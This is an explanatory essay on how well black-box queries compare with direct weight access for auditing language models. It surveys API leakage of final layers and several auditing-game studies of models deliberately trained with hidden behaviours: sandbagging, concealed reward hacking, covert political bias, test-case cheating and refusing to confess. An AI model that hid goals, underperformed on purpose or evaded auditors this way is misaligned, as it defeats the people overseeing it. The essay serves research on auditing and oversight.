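In an online discussion of the rank method, one person asked whether it could measure the dimension of a layer in the brain's language areas. They suggested giving people a prompt and estimating the probability of each possible next word from many responses, perhaps from many different people. Another participant objected that the method works on a language model only because the model's output, which has one number for each token in the vocabulary, is much wider than its hidden state, and that it is unclear how to get anything equivalent from the cortex. This participant added that researchers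 can instead record many neurons at once and estimate the dimension of their joint activity, which is useful in some brain areas, such as the hippocampal formation.

The objection's conclusion is right, but there is a bigger problem. People know tens of thousands of words, so a table of word probabilities could be wide enough. But we have no reason to think that the brain multiplies a list of neural activities by a fixed matrix and applies a softmax to the result. Without that step, the rank of the table would describe people's word choices and needn't equal the dimension of any layer. Pooling answers from different people would make the problem worse, as averaging over hidden chains of thought does with a reasoning model.

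Nobody could collect the data from a person, either. If a word comes up once in 100,000 responses, one person would have to answer the same prompt every second, without a break, for almost four months before researchers could measure the word's probability to within 10%.

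## How far can black-box inference replace direct access?

In early 2024, two teams showed how APIs leak a model's width and most of its final layer. The teams disagreed about whether providers should stop the leak.

### Vulnerability or accountability

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a security flaw. They warned every provider they knew to be affected, sent advance copies of their paper to others that might be, and deleted the data from their attack on OpenAI's models. They defend publication by arguing that malicious people would probably have found such a simple attack anyway, and the other team's discovery supports this. They see no immediate practical consequences of learning a final layer and are mainly concerned about what could follow. They leave open whether attacks like theirs threaten providers more than distillation does.

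Finlayson and colleagues prefer to call the leak a feature. Customers who can detect a changed model have more reason to trust the provider, and a provider can use the model image to prove that an output came from its model. The researchers conclude that these benefits outweigh the harms, because a competitor can't improve its own model by learning the width of someone else's, and full outputs only lower the cost of known threats, such as copying a model or reconstructing a hidden prompt. They therefore see no need for providers to change their APIs.

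The two teams largely agree that the leak does little harm today. They differ on whether to close it before someone finds a way to do more with it, and providers have mostly chosen to close it. This weakens the accountability argument, because customers can check a provider this way only while the provider allows it. Even with complete logprobs, a customer learns only which final layer produced an answer, which is useful for catching a swapped model but doesn't show whether the model is safe.

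### Why auditors want more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) considers what an outside auditor needs to judge a model's risks. It gives five arguments against relying on queries.

An auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. If a fault appears on one prompt in 100,000, an auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts still has a 37% chance of missing it. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, could be far rarer.

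An auditor limited to queries also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A commercial service may filter prompts and answers, and an outsider sees only the combined result of the model and its filters. Someone who tested only Claude Fable 5, for example, would learn little about what its weights could do if the safeguards failed.

The choice of questions can make the results misleading. A model may pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without removing the bias.

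Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because the reasons language models give often don't match what determined their answers. When queries do reveal a fault, they provide little information about its cause. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may leave the cause in place.

An auditor with direct access can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each number inside the model would affect its output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities return. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access as well, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public to trust an unsafe system.

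Their point about the number of prompts is sound, but direct access doesn't give a guarantee, because, as they acknowledge, nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly enough. An auditor can also get some of the benefits of gradients without direct access. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

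*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit requires at least black-box access. Queries test the actual system, work on any design and carry less risk than handing over the weights. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access. Its argument is compatible with Casper's position, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

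### One architecture with different aims

A model's architecture is a poor guide to its behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) contains 56 models that share the architecture of Llama 3.3 70B, but each was fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include withholding information from users who might harm animals and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

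The models with these two behaviours have the same width, 8,192, and the same number of layers, 80. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which doesn't change a model's shape. If they didn't train the final layer, the two models also share that layer and every signature that depends on it. If they did train it, the signatures would distinguish the models but wouldn't show which one favours Russia.

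The difference shows up in the models' answers, so a customer could in principle find it, but they would have to know what to ask. In a third AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A customer could use that model for months without seeing anything unusual.

### What auditors found with different access

Researchers have tested the value of access with auditing games, in which some people plant a hidden behaviour in a model and others try to find it. In the best-known game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only API access.

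That result fits Casper's argument, but only one team worked without direct access, and its failure could easily have been bad luck. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game how much the weights alone would have helped.

Auditors with more access still did poorly in a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team five models and asked which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. In the first phase, the team could question the models and read their activations, and it classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. When the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

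Activation readings pointed to sandbagging in one model, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found them hard to trust. Training was more useful, since a single correct example restored the full performance of the sandbagging models, although it sometimes improved the honest ones too. This supports Casper's case for letting auditors fine-tune, but it is weak evidence about access in general because it comes from one team testing five models that other researchers had designed to fool it.

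AuditBench allows a much larger comparison because its auditor is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh every time. The agent could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran it 16 times for each model and tool. The results include:

| Extra tool | Needs direct access? | Success rate |
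|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | no | 51.6% |
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | yes | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs for the tool. Honesty steering changes the target's activations by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. It did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

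The best black-box tools outperformed every tool that used activations, but most of their lead came from the helper. Without it, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chatting. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The experiment therefore measures both how much information each tool provided and how well one small model used it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool is packaged to matter less as agents improve.

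The winning tools also require more access than "black-box" suggests. Many commercial chat APIs don't let customers remove the chat format or make the model write the user's message, so an ordinary customer might have only the 35.5% option.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The training method explains part of the variation in AuditBench. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. All of them were also trained not to confess, some more strongly than others. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models with the weaker training, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

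In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own words reveal what it is doing. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as deciding whether to buy a car by looking at only two of its ten listed features. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some learned to give false ones, and some had no training in giving reasons.

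An agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the others. Its accuracy depended on what else it received:

| Extra information | Models with true reasons | Models without reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
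| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

The last three methods require direct access. Relevance patching uses gradients in a refined way to estimate how much each feature affected the decision. The logit lens applies the final layer to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they make most likely. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another. The margin of error is about two points either way, so only relevance patching clearly helped when the model gave no reasons or false ones. When the reasons were true, asking the model for them worked at least as well.

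Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's stated reasons, Z the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,Z) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;Z \mid D,V,X)}$$

The conditional mutual information I measures how much information Z adds about the new decision beyond what the agent could learn from D, V and X. The tool can't help if I is zero, and it can add at most 10 percentage points if I is 0.02 nats.

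Direct access should therefore help most when queries are scarce, and the experiment supports this. For models that gave no reasons or false reasons, relevance patching added about 10 points when the agent had seen three decisions, but only about 4 or 5 when it had seen ten. An auditor who could observe a model's decision in every possible case wouldn't need the weights to predict its behaviour, but real auditors see only a small fraction of cases and may miss behaviour that has a rare trigger.

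Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models in *How to train your model organism* and found that the narrow training had damaged the models' ability to chat and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original Gemma's. They then retrained the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. Its poor score in the original test may therefore partly reflect damaged models.

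Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of them. All three of their internal tools helped uncover the racial bias, but one, honesty steering, made the age bias harder to find. An auditor with only black-box access did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79), which agrees with the Pando result on models that gave true reasons.

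Black-box audits worked in these experiments because auditors could read the model's full reasoning, which customers can't do with models like GPT-6 Astra. Letting auditors read it would be a fairly easy way to give them more access, though Pando shows that stated reasons can be false.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a tool's success on planted behaviours may not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training. Direct access has shown a clearer advantage on a narrower task, detecting when a model describes things that aren't in an image. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), every method that used internal signals beat the methods based on output probabilities at finding errors that came from the model's language habits, by 0.12 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For errors that depended on the image, the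 best methods of both kinds were about equal.

### Having the weights without understanding them

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers should be able to extract a model's secret from its activations, because the model can't use the secret without representing it somewhere. That premise is hard to dispute, but the model may represent the secret in a form that nobody recognises.

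One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the sparse autoencoder, 8 of 16 with it, and 15 of 16 with a helper-based black-box tool.

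Pando explains more precisely what goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave to a car's features. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation in scores depended on which feature was being scored, and only about another 2% on whether the model used that feature in its decision. The logit lens could show that the model represented the car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. With relevance patching, whether the model used the feature explained about 56% of the variation.

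The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better auditor for these models. After 78 experiments, its auditor was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching. This is discouraging because the models were small, the rules were simple, and the weights were fully available. Similarly, researchers in the microprocessor study had complete access to a chip but learned little about how it worked.

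Activation oracles, a more recent tool, are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting models, reports that they don't clearly help auditing agents. The oracles did well on some AuditBench behaviours, so their value may depend on the target.

The experiments support a modest version of Casper and colleagues' claim. Someone with the weights can do everything an API customer can, and can also fine-tune the model and compute gradients, both of which have helped in controlled tests. But Casper and colleagues accept that direct access isn't sufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor with the weights and poor tools can easily do worse than one with only API access who asks good questions.

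### Access without handing over the model

Providers worry that auditors will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. A provider could give vetted researchers a richer API, run their analyses on its own servers, and return only the results. Researchers could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and its data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Fine-tuning APIs already run training on the provider's servers, so auditors wouldn't need a copy of the weights for the kind of training that worked best in the sandbagging game.

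A richer API can leak more than the provider intends. Suppose it returned hidden states as well as logits for the four-token model. The hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1) give token A logits of 1 and 3. If A's row of W is (a, b), then

$$a + 2b = 1, \qquad 3a + b = 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 1,\; b = 0$$

This is A's true row, without the unknown matrix G that limits an ordinary customer. For a width of 4,096, the same calculation needs 4,096 sufficiently varied prompts. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and suggest a process for developers to object to particular requests and have someone else decide.

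Auditors could instead work at the provider's premises, where they could use the weights freely but not take them away. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities in person. Financial auditors also handle confidential information under non-disclosure agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that AI companies' own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

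Some questions can be answered with much less access. A third party that held only a model's ellipsoid could check whether an output came from that model's final layer. DiFR could help an auditor at the developer's site check which model produced an answer, though neither check would reveal the model's aims.

Providers have little reason to offer deeper access voluntarily. When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, all publicly known outside audits of leading models had been black-box. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that other methods, such as testing a system's inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying its performance than direct access to its source code.

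Under Article 92 of the final EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough to show it. It can request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

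The article doesn't mention weights, although "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover tests that use them. It gives these powers only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. A customer has no right to inspect the model behind an API and still has to infer what it is from its outputs.
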